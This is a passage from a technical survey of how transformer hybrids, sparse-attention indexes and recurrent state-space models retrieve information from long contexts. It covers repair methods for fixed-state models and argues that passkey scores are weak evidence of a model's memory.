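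If retrieval is concentrated in so few heads, a hybrid shouldn't need whole attention layers. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) tested this in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, using Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads. They removed one head at a time, measured how much worse the model did at looking up values in a list, and ranked the heads by the drop in performance. They then kept the top few, replaced the rest with recurrent heads similar to Mamba-2's, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original model. The table gives scores in percent for list lookup and for SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages.

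| Attention heads kept | List lookup | SWDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 |
| 512, trained the same way | 99.4 | 75.3 |
| Original Llama-3.2-1B | 99.3 | 78.6 |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, restored nearly all of the list-lookup score and most of the SWDE score. The lookup score is a generous measure because the researchers used the same task to choose the heads. They didn't use SWDE to choose them, so the rise in that score from 27.7% to 71.1% is better evidence. A second model, built from Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave similar results.

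With these heads in place, Bick and colleagues could shrink one dimension of the recurrent state from 64 to 8 with little loss. While designing Jamba-1.5, AI21 had found that Mamba-2 beat the original Mamba when each was used alone, but that the original did better when combined with attention, despite its smaller state. Both results suggest that a large state partly substitutes for looking back at earlier tokens, so a hybrid model benefits less from one.

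### What a sliding window can reach

In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) compared sliding-window attention with methods that convert a pretrained Transformer to linear attention. For the sliding window, they changed no weights and let each token read only the first four tokens of the text and the most recent ones, for example 512 in total. The first four matter because Transformers learn to direct surplus attention to the start of the text, and their output degrades badly without those tokens.

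The table gives passkey scores in percent for Llama-3.1-8B with a 512-token window. LoLCATs and Liger-GLA, two of the conversion methods, combine linear attention with a window of the same size. The first row shows how much of the text fits inside the window.

| | 500 tokens | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text in the window | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Sliding window | 100 | 69.0 | 33.6 | 19.0 |
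| LoLCATs | 100 | 65.6 | 24.6 | 8.8 |
| Liger-GLA | 73.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The sliding window did best of the three at every length, but its score roughly halved each time the text doubled. Once a needle is outside the window, no layer can read it directly, but one layer can copy its information into a later token and the next layer can copy it onward. With 32 layers and a window of 512, the theoretical limit of this relay is about 16,000 tokens. In practice the relay seems weak, since the passkey scores are only a little above the share of the text in the window. However, at 2,000 tokens the model found 51% of numbers and 65% of UUIDs in essays. The relay also has to run before the question arrives, so, as in a fixed-state model, what gets copied can't depend on the question.

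The linear attention in LoLCATs should have added information from outside the window, yet LoLCATs scored lower than the window alone. This finding applies to quick conversions, which used 20 to 40 million training tokens here, and not to linear attention in general. The 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet that Le and colleagues trained from scratch found every passkey at 4,000 tokens, where the window found 19%. One converted model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, also outscored the 512-token window on LongBench, a set of tasks with real documents, by 27.3% to 17.4%.

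### Searching the cache with a tree

To retrieve information from any distance, a model has to keep the whole cache. Lufkin and colleagues measured how much of the cache a model uses by finding, for each query, the smallest set of tokens that together receive most of the attention. In novels of about 260,000 tokens, each set was small, but the sets differed so much that over many queries they covered nearly the whole text, so a token that isn't useful for one query may be needed for a later one.

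In most sparse attention, the indexer still scores every token or block. Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Sparse Attention* that at 10 million tokens, indexing takes 98% of the time a typical sparse attention layer spends reading a prompt. To make the whole search subquadratic, the indexer has to skip most of the text as well.

The method of Lufkin and colleagues, who work at the company Zyphra, arranges the cache as a tree. It groups neighboring keys into chunks, summarizes each chunk, groups the summaries into larger chunks, and so on. With four items per chunk and six levels, each summary at the top covers 4,096 tokens, so a text of 262,144 tokens has only 64 of them. The search for a token then works as follows:

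1. The query scores the summaries at the top level. Each score estimates how much attention the tokens under that summary would receive in total.
2. The indexer keeps the highest-scoring summaries until their combined share of the estimated attention reaches a threshold p, such as 95%. It drops the rest, along with everything below them.
3. The query scores the items under the summaries that remain, and the selection repeats at each level down to the individual tokens.
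4. Ordinary attention reads the selected tokens, plus the first token of the text and the most recent ones.

The search misses a needle if its chunk's summary doesn't reflect it. Suppose four chunks hold four keys each. In one chunk, the needle's key has a dot product of 6 with the query and the other three keys have 0. In the other chunks, every key has a dot product of 2. Attention exponentiates these numbers, so the needle's chunk should get a weight of e⁶ + 3, or about 406, and each of the others 4e², or about 30. The needle's chunk should therefore get 82% of the attention.

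Now suppose each summary is the average of its keys. The average dot product in the needle's chunk is 1.5, which gives an estimated weight of 4e^1.5, or about 18. The estimates for the other chunks are still 30 each, because their keys are all alike. The needle's chunk now gets only 17% of the total estimated weight, and the three filler chunks together get 83%. With p = 0.8, the indexer keeps the filler and drops the needle. With p = 0.9, it keeps all four chunks and finds the needle, but saves no computation.

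Zyphra's summaries are better than plain averages. The true weight of a chunk with keys k_j is the exponential of

F(q) = log Σ_j exp(q^T k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the keys. Training chooses a small set of reference queries, 16 in the main experiments. For each one, the summary stores the straight-line approximation to F that is exact at that reference query, and the indexer uses the largest of the 16 estimates. If the actual query resembles one of the references, the estimate is accurate. But F curves upward, so a straight-line approximation can never be above it. A summary can therefore underestimate a chunk but not overestimate it, and the risk is greatest for queries unlike any of the references.

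Errors can also compound across levels. If each level keeps 95% of the estimated attention (p = 0.95), six levels keep about 0.95⁶, or 74%. At p = 0.8, they keep 26%. A needle that receives most of the attention should still be found, but evidence spread thinly over many places may be lost. Lufkin and colleagues point out that with a fixed p, the share kept shrinks toward zero as longer texts require deeper trees. Raising p to compensate could make the search quadratic again.

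They added this search to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by training only the reference queries, on a billion tokens. The six-level version scored 93.3% on RULER, against 96.0% with full attention, while reading 1% to 6% of the cached keys. It read about half as many keys for needles in repeated filler as for a typical RULER task, and about 1.6 times as many for haystacks made of similar needles. Retrieval declined more in Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a hybrid without position encoding.

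All these accuracy tests stop at 256,000 tokens. Zyphra's figures for longer texts, such as a speedup of about 400 times over full attention at a billion tokens, come from a model of the hardware. Nobody has tested whether retrieval stays accurate in a tree deep enough for texts that long.

### Searching the cache by content

A tree over neighboring tokens works best when related tokens are close together. Latent Sparse Attention, developed at Prefrontal AI and ETH Zurich, groups keys by similarity instead. It shortens each key with a learned projection, adds up every four neighboring keys, and clusters similar sums. It then compares each query with the center of each cluster and attends to the tokens in the best-matching clusters, the first few tokens, and a window of recent ones.

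The simplest search compares the query with every cluster center. This takes far fewer comparisons, but the work is still quadratic. The tree version groups clusters into larger clusters and keeps a fixed number of candidates at each level, so the number of comparisons per query grows only with the logarithm of the text length.

This search can lose a needle in several ways. Adding up neighboring keys makes each one harder to detect. If a needle's key and three identical filler keys all have length 1, and the needle's key is at a right angle to the fillers, its similarity to their combined sum is 1/√10, or 0.32, instead of 1. The tree version also loses a needle if its branch ranks just below the cutoff at any level, because the search doesn't go back. The method also makes one selection for all heads, based on the sum of their queries. If only a few heads do the retrieving, the other heads'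 queries could dominate that sum. The tree of Lufkin and colleagues avoids this problem by searching separately for each head.

Kubicek and colleagues tested models on up to 10 million tokens and report accuracy similar to the original attention's across a variety of tasks. At 10 million tokens, a single layer using their method processed a prompt 22.7 times as fast as one using GLM-5.3-Flash's own sparse attention, and 72.4 times as fast as one using full attention in Qwen-3.8-27B. Their main summary of results covers the version that compares the query with every cluster, but they say the tree version follows a similar trend.

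*AttentionIndex* (2026) adds a second check because summaries can blur individual tokens. It first uses clusters to narrow the cache to about 24,000 candidates, then scores each candidate with the model's original indexer. If a needle's cluster is selected, the indexer scores the needle by its own key. The extra scoring limits the speedup to 1.3 to 1.8 times at a million tokens, compared with scoring everything.

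The company Subquadratic reports that its model SubQ achieves near-perfect single-needle retrieval up to 12 million tokens and scores 92.6% on RULER at 4 million. The RULER score is more informative, since even a pure Mamba-2 model can find single needles almost perfectly at 4,000 tokens.

### Is there a limit to how little a model can search?

All these indexes rely on patterns in the text. Lufkin and colleagues argue that a model would need full quadratic attention if the text were random tokens and it might have to retrieve any of them, because no summary could rule out a large part of the text. They don't prove this, and it can't be true of every lookup, because a hash table finds an exact match among random entries without comparing the query with each one. The argument is stronger when the query only resembles the key, as it usually does in attention.

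Natural text is more favorable. In novels of up to about 260,000 tokens, the number of tokens that received most of the attention in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B grew more slowly than the length of the text. If this holds for longer texts, a good index could keep the search subquadratic without losing much. But an average over novels is weak evidence about a phonebook, where every line could be the answer and the lines look alike.

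## What repairs have been tried on fixed-state models, and how well do they work?

Hybrids recover retrieval by adding a KV cache. Other repairs use no attention layers and instead change how a fixed-state model reads, how large its state is, or how much text it must take in at once. Several let a model find a passkey in texts many times longer than those it was trained on. The gains are much smaller on harder tasks, except when the method lets the model go back to the text.

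### DeciMamba: dropping tokens inside the network

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *DeciMamba*, traced the original Mamba's failures on long texts to forgetting that adds up. Because each token's step size Δ_t governs erasing as well as writing, an item from position j keeps this share of its strength by the end of a text of L tokens:

exp(A (Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_L)), where A is a negative learned constant

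Even a token that the layer barely writes adds a little to the sum. Suppose A is −1 and every filler token has a step size of 0.001. After 2,000 tokens, e^(−2), or 13.5%, of the item remains. After 16,000 tokens, e^(−16), or about 0.00001%, remains. Real step sizes can make this worse. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, the sum grew exponentially with text length in the two layers that used information from furthest back.

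DeciMamba shortens the sum by removing tokens:

1. The researchers measure how far back each layer looks on average, and select the layers that look furthest.
2. While the model reads a prompt, each selected layer averages a token's step sizes over all its channels and uses the result as an importance score.
3. The layer keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens and drops the rest, so later layers never process them.
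4. Each further selected layer keeps fewer tokens than the one before.
5. While the model generates its answer, it drops nothing.

In the example above, a layer that kept only 2,000 of the 16,000 filler tokens would bring the item back to 13.5%. Dropping a token with a tiny step size loses little, because the layer would have added almost none of it to the state.

Ben-Kish and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and DeciMamba, both with 130 million parameters, to find a five-digit passkey in 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Mamba could then find it in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and DeciMamba in texts of up to 128,000, the longest length tested. In one layer, the step sizes marked the passkey's exact position, so the importance score suits this task very well. Fine-tuning on the task also gave both models a chance to learn what to mark.

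In a harder document-retrieval test, the model received a question and a set of documents and had to name the matching one. Both models trained on sets of 11 documents, or about 2,000 tokens per set. A set of 160 documents came to about 32,000 tokens. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Number of documents | 10 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 68.3 | 64.7 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
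| DeciMamba | 67.7 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 49.7 | 37.0 | 26.3 | 5.3 |

In document retrieval, DeciMamba declined at much longer lengths than Mamba, but it had nearly failed by 32,000 tokens, whereas it still found passkeys at 128,000. The documents all look alike, so no token stands out the way a passkey does.

Without fine-tuning, the method helped less. It raised the average score of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on the 16 English LongBench tasks by about 2.5 points, to 8.3. The model's TriviaQA score rose from 3.9 to 12.6, but its score for finding the passage that matches a summary rose only from 0 to 1.5.

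DeciMamba also saves computation. At 128,000 tokens it took 1.1 seconds instead of 2.1, because only the first half of the layers had to process the whole text. The main drawback is that it may drop something important, since a layer usually scores tokens before it has processed the question. The results also depend heavily on which layer drops tokens first, and researchers have to choose both that layer and the number of tokens to keep.

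### LongMamba: filtering only the channels with long memory

*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia et al., 2025) applies a similar filter more narrowly. (An unrelated 2023 project is also called LongMamba, so scores published under that name may belong to either.) A Mamba layer processes many channels in parallel, each with its own part of the state. Most channels are local, meaning they respond only to recent tokens. The global channels can use everything within the training length, but they fail to reach further back when the text gets longer.

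The method needs no training and has four steps:

1. For each channel, multiply the gate values over a text of the training length. If the product is above a set threshold, the channel is global.
2. Record how large each global channel's step sizes usually are on samples of the training data.
3. Use these records to choose a cutoff for the length of the new text, so that the total forgetting over the whole text matches the total over a text of the training length.
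4. While reading, let each global channel skip every token whose step size is below the cutoff. The gate becomes 1 and the write becomes 0, so that part of the state stays exactly as it was.

If a model trained on 2,000-token sequences reads a 16,000-token text, each global channel will usually take in fewer than 2,000 tokens, because the tokens it keeps have larger steps than average. Local channels still process every token. Unlike in DeciMamba, skipped tokens stay in the sequence, so later layers can use them. The method also doesn't require choosing pruning ratios for each dataset.

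Ye and colleagues report up to 4.8 times the accuracy of ordinary Mamba models and up to 2.6 times that of the previous best method on LongBench-E, a version of LongBench with similar numbers of texts in each length range. Such ratios can look impressive when the starting score is close to zero. DeciMamba, for example, raised Mamba's score on the longest HotpotQA texts almost 18-fold, but only from 0.18 to 3.19. Using the cutoff on a new text also assumes that its step sizes resemble those in the samples. The step sizes for repeated filler may not, because filler is far more predictable than ordinary text.

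Both filters slow forgetting, whereas Chen and colleagues made Mamba-2 forget faster. But a skipped token also adds nothing to the state, so filtering may help when the state keeps growing as well as when it fades.

Another method, ReMamba, chooses which tokens to keep based on the end of the prompt, where the question usually is. *Train What You Run* (2026) describes how it works on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. After the model reads the whole prompt, a small trained selector compares tokens from the early part with the last token and keeps the best matches. The model must then do a second reading, although of a shorter sequence. In a test with prompts of up to 5,500 tokens, the selector reduced the first 990 tokens of the longest prompts to nine. A better way of training the selector raised the average LongBench-E score by 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the training schedule, which is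 a small gain but larger than chance would explain.

### StateX: enlarging the state after pretraining

Filtering can protect what the state holds, but it doesn't increase the state's capacity. A larger state requires more computation at every training step, so Shen and colleagues pretrain with a small state and then enlarge it in only a few layers.

How StateX enlarges the state depends on the model's design. GLA has several heads, each with its own keys, values and state, and StateX merges them into one. For example, two heads whose keys and values have two numbers each store two 2-by-2 grids, or 8 numbers in total. The merged head has keys and values of four numbers and stores a 4-by-4 grid, or 16 numbers. Merging adds no parameters, because the keys and values contain the same numbers as before. In general, merging H heads makes a layer's state H times as large.

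In Mamba-2, the heads already share their keys, so merging heads wouldn't work. StateX instead makes the keys and queries longer. Making them four times as long adds less than 1% to the parameter count and should reduce interference, because random keys overlap half as much at that length.

The model then trains on another 10 billion tokens. Shen and colleagues found that keeping the old weights in the modified parts could hurt performance, so they reinitialize all the recurrent blocks in GLA, but only the weights that produce keys and queries in Mamba-2. The table compares StateX with ordinary models given the same amount of further training. The needle scores are average percentages over texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and the needle test for GLA differs from the one for Mamba-2.

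| Model | Ordinary state, millions of numbers | Enlarged state | Ordinary needle score | StateX needle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA, 1.3B | 12.6 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 42.2 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 25.0 | 37.4 | 33.2 | 39.2 |

Both states grew by half, but GLA gained 16 points and Mamba-2 only 6. State size may not fully explain GLA's gain, because Shen and colleagues also found that GLA consistently does better with one head than with several, so the merging itself could have helped. On other recall tasks, the improvement was much smaller, at 3.4% of the ordinary score for GLA and 1.1% for Mamba-2.

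The larger state also slows reading and writing in the enlarged layers, because that work grows in proportion to state size. Expanding only some layers limits the slowdown and leaves the model with less to relearn.

### Log-linear attention: several states for different spans

Log-linear attention, introduced by Guo and colleagues, keeps several states instead of one. Each covers a stretch of text whose length is a power of two, with short stretches for recent tokens and long ones for older tokens. After 13 tokens, for example, one state covers the first eight, another the next four, and a third the latest token. The output is a weighted sum of what the query reads from each state:

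o_t = Σ_ℓ λ_t^(ℓ) M_t^(ℓ)

M_t^(ℓ) is the result from level ℓ, and λ_t^(ℓ) is that level's weight. The number of states grows only with the logarithm of the text length, so a million tokens need at most 20 states. Training on T tokens takes computation proportional to T log T, more than ordinary linear attention but far less than full attention.

This design is most useful for recent details. In a text of a million tokens, the oldest 524,288 still share one state, so a passkey near the start has to compete with the rest of them even if the model ignores all the other levels. If their keys are random and the layer writes them all equally strongly, the interference is only about 28% lower than with one state for the whole text. *Dynamic Linear Attention* (2026) reports that existing methods with several states, among which it counts log-linear attention, still get notably worse as texts get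 longer. It proposes memory that accounts for how much information each part of the text contains.

In the original version of log-linear attention, the level weights barely depend on the current token. They should favor older states for a question about the distant past and newer states for an ordinary word. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (Amin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the weights with a small two-layer network, which adds less than 0.007% to the number of parameters.

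They tested the change on MQAR with texts of 128 tokens. With 32 pairs, they report an average accuracy over five training runs of 60.9% for the original weights and 99.6% for the new ones. In a second set of runs, the averages were 2.9% for the original weights and 57.9% for the new ones. The 2.9% must be a mistake, because the best of those five runs scored 99.3%, which would bring the average to about 20% even if the other four scored zero. That run also shows that the original design could already store all 32 pairs when training succeeded, so the new weights mainly made training succeed more often.

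When text length increased from 128 to 256 tokens, accuracy was 3.3% with the original weights and 33.2% with the new ones. In another test, the models had to pick out 16 tokens from noise and copy them. At 1,024 tokens, the new weights raised accuracy from 40.6% to 54.8%, but at 512 tokens the original weights did slightly better. The models were small and the texts short, so these results are weak evidence of whether the new weights would help retrieve a passkey from 100,000 tokens.

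A model can also store some tokens exactly in extra memory. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) gives a recurrent model a small cache alongside its state. The cache can't grow, so total memory is still fixed. At 340 million parameters, the combined model, called HOLA, retrieved RULER's needles much more reliably than Gated DeltaNet in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, 16 times its training length. It also beat a version with a cache of the same size that held only the most recent tokens, so the choice of which tokens to keep makes a difference.

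### Overflow prevention: answering from one chunk

The remaining methods keep the text available and give the state less to hold at a time. One of them comes from the overflow-prevention paper by Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, who had found that Falcon-Mamba made more mistakes as they added key-value pairs to a short text. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the text into chunks of a fixed size.
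2. Run the model on each chunk separately, with the question added at the end.
3. Compare how certain the model is about the next token after each chunk.
4. Continue from the state of the most certain chunk and ignore the others.

The model's certainty is a good guide to which chunk contains a passkey. After a chunk with only filler, the model can only guess the first digit. If it gives all ten digits the same probability, its uncertainty is 3.3 bits. After the chunk with the passkey, its uncertainty should be close to zero. The method can fail when another chunk contains a similar number, because the model may be just as certain of a wrong answer.

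Overflow prevention needs no training, and it raised overall LongBench scores by 14% for Falcon3-Mamba-7B, 28% for Falcon-Mamba-7B, 50% for RecurrentGemma-9B and 51% for RWKV-6-7B, relative to each model's ordinary score. It helped even on tasks that seem to require facts from different parts of a text, although the model answers from a single chunk. This suggests that the models made little use of connections between different parts when they read the whole text.

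The state never has to hold more than one chunk, so a longer text doesn't add interference. But the model must have the question while it processes the chunks. To answer a new question, it has to process them again or keep a saved state for each chunk, and the number of saved states would grow with the text.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Reading*, likewise argue that recurrent models are badly suited to taking in a whole text at once. Their model reads one part at a time and writes summaries as it goes. This took a 3-billion-parameter model with sliding-window attention from 5.68% below comparable full-attention models on LongBench to 3.61% above them. At 64,000 tokens, they measured inference at twice the speed of full attention. A summary can combine information from many parts of a text, which a single chunk can't do, but it could easily omit a five-digit number that seems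 unimportant at first.

### NoteBank: saving passages and replaying them

Adding retrieval to recurrent models is not a new idea. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Resona*, had already proposed a framework for it. NoteBank, which Schmidhuber (2026), in *History Replays Itself*, introduced in October, needs neither extra training nor a separate search model. It has three steps:

1. As the model reads, NoteBank saves selected passages as text and labels them with features that the model has already computed. No question has arrived yet.
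2. When a question comes, NoteBank uses the same kind of features to find matching passages.
3. The model reads those passages again as ordinary input and answers.

At one million tokens, Gated DeltaNet averaged 1.7% on six RULER retrieval tasks alone and 70.3% with NoteBank. Schmidhuber found no significant decline in accuracy with NoteBank between 4,000 and one million tokens, so text length can't be the main cause of the remaining 30% of wrong answers. The causes could be passages that NoteBank didn't save, wrong matches, or mistakes during the second reading. NoteBank also improved results on LongBench and other long-context benchmarks for three recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B.

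NoteBank's store is outside the recurrent state, so it helps the model without increasing the state's capacity. The replay works because a few short passages fit well within that capacity. The increase from 1.7% to 70.3% therefore doesn't mean that Gated DeltaNet can remember a million tokens.

NoteBank adds at most 0.025% to the computation, and its store is about 1/2,600 the size of the KV cache of a Transformer with the same width and depth. For a 24-layer Transformer of width 2,048, the cache for a million tokens would take about 197 gigabytes, so the store would take about 76 megabytes. That is roughly twice the size of the state of the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet that Le and colleagues trained. The store is small because it holds text, and each token's number in the vocabulary takes only a few bytes.

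NoteBank still has to select what to save before it processes the question. A number hidden in an essay stands out from the surrounding text, but a question about a phonebook could ask for any entry, so NoteBank would have to save nearly every line.

### Forgetting, capacity and ways around the limit

The repairs were evaluated on different models with different tests, so their scores can't be used to rank them. They also differ in how memory changes as the text grows and in whether the model needs to see the question before the text.

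| Repair | What it changes | Memory as the text grows | Needs the question while reading | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed forgetting | How fast the state decays | Constant | No | None |
| State passing | Which starting states the model trains on | Constant | No | Brief |
| DeciMamba, LongMamba | Which tokens change the state | Constant | No | None required |
| StateX | The size of the state | Constant, but larger | No | 10 billion tokens |
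| Log-linear attention | The number of states | Grows with the logarithm of the length | No | Full training |
| Overflow prevention | How much text one state must hold | The whole text stays available | Yes | None |
| NoteBank | Where the model keeps old passages | Grows with the passages saved | Only for the replay | None |
| Hybrids | Some layers keep a KV cache | Grows in proportion to the length | No | Usually full training |

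The methods in the first three rows address forgetting and unfamiliar states. They can restore retrieval of a passkey, which takes up almost no room in the state. Lindqvist and Orvieto's sentence repetition and extra weights also work within the existing capacity. None of these methods would help with a phonebook too large for the state, because a filter could not safely drop any entry.

StateX and log-linear attention add capacity. If the number of pairs a model can hold is proportional to its state size, as Lindqvist and Orvieto measured in single layers, StateX's larger states should hold about 50% more pairs. That would help with a phonebook slightly over the limit but not with one ten times too long. Log-linear attention adds states as the text grows, but only one each time the length doubles.

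Like hybrids, overflow prevention and NoteBank avoid the limit because information lost from the state is still available elsewhere. With overflow prevention, a model could search a phonebook of any length in chunks of a hundred lines, as long as its confidence was low for chunks that lacked the name. It would have to read the whole book for each question, while a hybrid could read it once and then answer many.

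## What does a passkey score prove about a model's memory?

The design of the passkey test explains much of why these repairs helped more with passkeys than with harder tasks. A model can get a perfect score by keeping about 16 bits through a long stretch of filler and returning them when asked, so the score doesn't show that it could have returned other details from a text of that length.

### A longer prompt adds almost nothing to remember

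The five filler sentences are about 25 tokens long, so a prompt of a million tokens repeats them about 40,000 times. Anyone who knows the sentences can describe the whole prompt with three numbers: how many repetitions it has, which repetition comes just before the passkey, and the passkey itself. These take 15.3, 15.3 and 15.6 bits, about 46 in total. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 33 bits. Making the prompt a hundred times longer therefore adds only about 13 bits, none of which are needed to output the passkey.

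Ordinary prose adds far more information than the repeated filler in a passkey test. If a model predicts an essay with a perplexity of 10, each token carries about 3.3 bits of new information on average. Lengthening the essay from 10,000 tokens to a million then adds about 3.3 million bits, and a later question could depend on any of them.

The passkey is also easy to recognize as the thing to keep. A program with 16 bits of long-term memory and a rule for storing the number after "The pass key is" would score 100% at any length. The exponential law that Chen and colleagues fitted describes this kind of test, so it doesn't apply to texts full of different facts.

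Keeping 16 bits for that long is still hard for a recurrent layer. For a number to keep half its strength after a million tokens, a constant forget gate would have to be about 0.9999993. The layer must also keep a million small updates from obscuring the number. Prompt length therefore measures how long a stored item lasts, but it is a poor measure of how many items the state can hold.

*Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced Gated DeltaNet, similarly distinguishes between tests that use repeated filler and tests that use essays. Repeated filler gives a model little to memorize, so the test measures retention. With essays, the model stores much more and has to clear out what it doesn't need. At 4,000 tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet found 99.0% of numbers in repeated filler and 18.6% in essays. DeltaNet has no forget gate, so its memory of the passkey didn't fade, but it also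 didn't clear out the essay text.

### Why a failure tells more than a pass

Almost any working model can pass an easy test, so a pass is weak evidence of a good memory. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of models with a dependable memory pass, and so do 80% of models without one. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model's memory is dependable by only 1.24 (0.99/0.80), while a failure multiplies the odds that it is not by 20 (0.20/0.01). Any test that most weak models pass has this kind of imbalance.

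A passkey failure can show that a model has lost information only if the input is within the training length. On longer inputs, a Transformer can score zero even though the passkey is still in its cache, and a recurrent model can fail because its state is unlike those it reached in training.

Even within the training length, a failure doesn't prove that the model would also fail on ordinary text. Le and colleagues' larger GLA did much better with essays than with repeated filler. *Gated Delta Networks* reports a smaller gap for Gated DeltaNet, which retrieved 88.4% of passkeys in repeated filler and 99.8% of numbers in essays at 2,000 tokens. A failure also doesn't show that the state has lost the number, since Lindqvist and Orvieto recovered many missing answers just by rewording the prompt.

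### What the kernelized linear attention study shows

*Kernelized Linear Attention* (Ghriss and Chakraborty, 2026) gives a clear example of a model that passes the easy test and fails harder ones. It introduces KATA, a family of linear-attention models that multiply each key by itself before storing it. This squares the similarity between a query and a key, so an overlap of 0.2 between two keys counts as only 0.04. This reduces interference but makes the state much larger. KATA-M1 turns a key of 64 numbers into 2,080, while KATA-M2 squares each half separately and gets 1,056.

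They trained language models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, using sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table gives percentage scores on RULER's single-needle tasks, first at 1,000 tokens and then at 2,000, with 500 examples per length.

| Model | Passkey | Number in essays | UUID in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax Transformer | 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 | 95.6 / 93.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.6 / 95.4 | 38.4 / 74.8 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
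| KATA-M1 | 99.4 / 99.0 | 98.6 / 91.0 | 75.8 / 45.8 |
| KATA-M2 | 100 / 97.4 | 100 / 93.4 | 91.0 / 61.6 |
| KATA-M1 with the delta rule | 99.8 / 95.0 | 100 / 99.0 | 90.8 / 58.4 |

At both lengths, the five models' passkey scores differ by less than five points, while their UUID scores differ by more than 90. Someone who saw only the passkey column would conclude that all five have equally good memories.

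Ghriss and Chakraborty attribute Gated DeltaNet's decline across the three tasks to increasingly complex needles, which they describe as a word, a seven-digit number and a UUID. But in the settings Hsieh and colleagues published, the passkey and essay tasks both hide a seven-digit number and differ only in the haystack. Unless Ghriss and Chakraborty changed the passkey task, the drop from 99.6% to 38.4% between these two tasks comes from replacing repeated sentences with essays, not from a more complex needle.

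The haystack stays the same between the essay and UUID tasks, so that comparison does test the needle. Gated DeltaNet's results at 1,000 tokens fit into a small grid with one cell missing:

| | Seven-digit number | UUID |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | 99.6 | Not in RULER |
| Essays | 38.4 | 0.4 |

Testing UUIDs in repeated sentences would provide the missing comparison. A high score would mean that the model can reproduce a UUID and that the essays cause the failure. A score near zero would mean that UUIDs are too hard for this model in any haystack.

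A UUID is also a longer answer, which lowers the score even if the model recalls each token equally well. Suppose the number takes seven tokens, the UUID takes 32, and errors are independent. A model that gets 38.4% of numbers right would get 1.3% of UUIDs right, so answer length could explain most of the drop at 1,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 27%, far above the actual 0.4%, so UUIDs must also be harder for this model in some other way.

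Gated DeltaNet's score on numbers in essays is also strange, because it nearly doubled from 38.4% when the text became twice as long. Memory loss would have lowered the score. With 500 examples per length, the rise is about 12 times its standard error, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. The small Transformer that Le and colleagues trained showed the same rise, even though it kept its whole cache. The 38.4% is therefore a poor measure of how much Gated DeltaNet's state can hold.

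A single trained model is weak evidence about a design. *Gated Delta Networks* and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) each report scores for a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet, and the two models were trained with nearly the same recipe. At 1,000 tokens, the first scored 98.4% on passkeys, 100% on numbers in essays and 86.6% on UUIDs, while the second scored 99.8%, 100% and 89.8%. But at 4,000 tokens, one returned 27.6% of UUIDs and the other 60.6%.

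A passkey prompt has one item that never changes, so it doesn't test how much a model can store or whether it can update what it has stored. The study's MQAR experiments test both, though on much smaller models. In the hardest capacity test, models trained on at most 64 key-value pairs had to recall 1,024. A KATA variant with a state of 67,584 numbers returned 95.8% of the values, while a Gated DeltaNet with 65,536 returned 41.9%. Gated DeltaNet did better at updating, where each of 64 keys appeared twice with different values and the model had to return the newer one. Even with a much smaller state, it scored 99.8%, while KATA-M1 scored 52.1%, about what it would get by choosing between the two values at random. Adding the delta rule to KATA-M1 raised its score to 100%.

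### Models that pass the simple test and fail the others

Hsieh and colleagues found the same gap in much larger models. Six of the 17 long-context chat models they tested retrieved every passkey at 128,000 tokens, but those six models' averages over all 13 RULER tasks at that length ranged from 65.0% to 94.4%.

The table shows four of the six and an early base version of the hybrid Jamba. In variable tracking, the text contains a chain of assignments such as X2 = X1, and the model must list every variable with a given value. In word counting, it must list the most frequent words. All scores are percentages at 128,000 tokens, except those in the last column.

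| Model | Passkey | Number in essays | All eight needle tasks | Variable tracking | Word counting | All 13 tasks | All 13 at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 84.8 | 99.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 96.6 |
| Yi-34B | 100 | 100 | 90.2 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 99.6 | 92.6 | 70.4 | 36.2 | 77.0 | 95.5 |
| LWM 7B | 100 | 100 | 83.4 | 15.2 | 29.1 | 65.0 | 82.3 |
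| Jamba 52B (hybrid) | 100 | 86.4 | 56.9 | 77.8 | 28.0 | 51.4 | 81.2 |

The last column matters because some models were already weak on the harder tasks in short texts. All five models still lost at least 15 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and none of that loss appears in their passkey scores. The Transformers had the whole text in their caches, so they must have had trouble using it. A fixed-state model can have the same trouble and can also lose information from the text.

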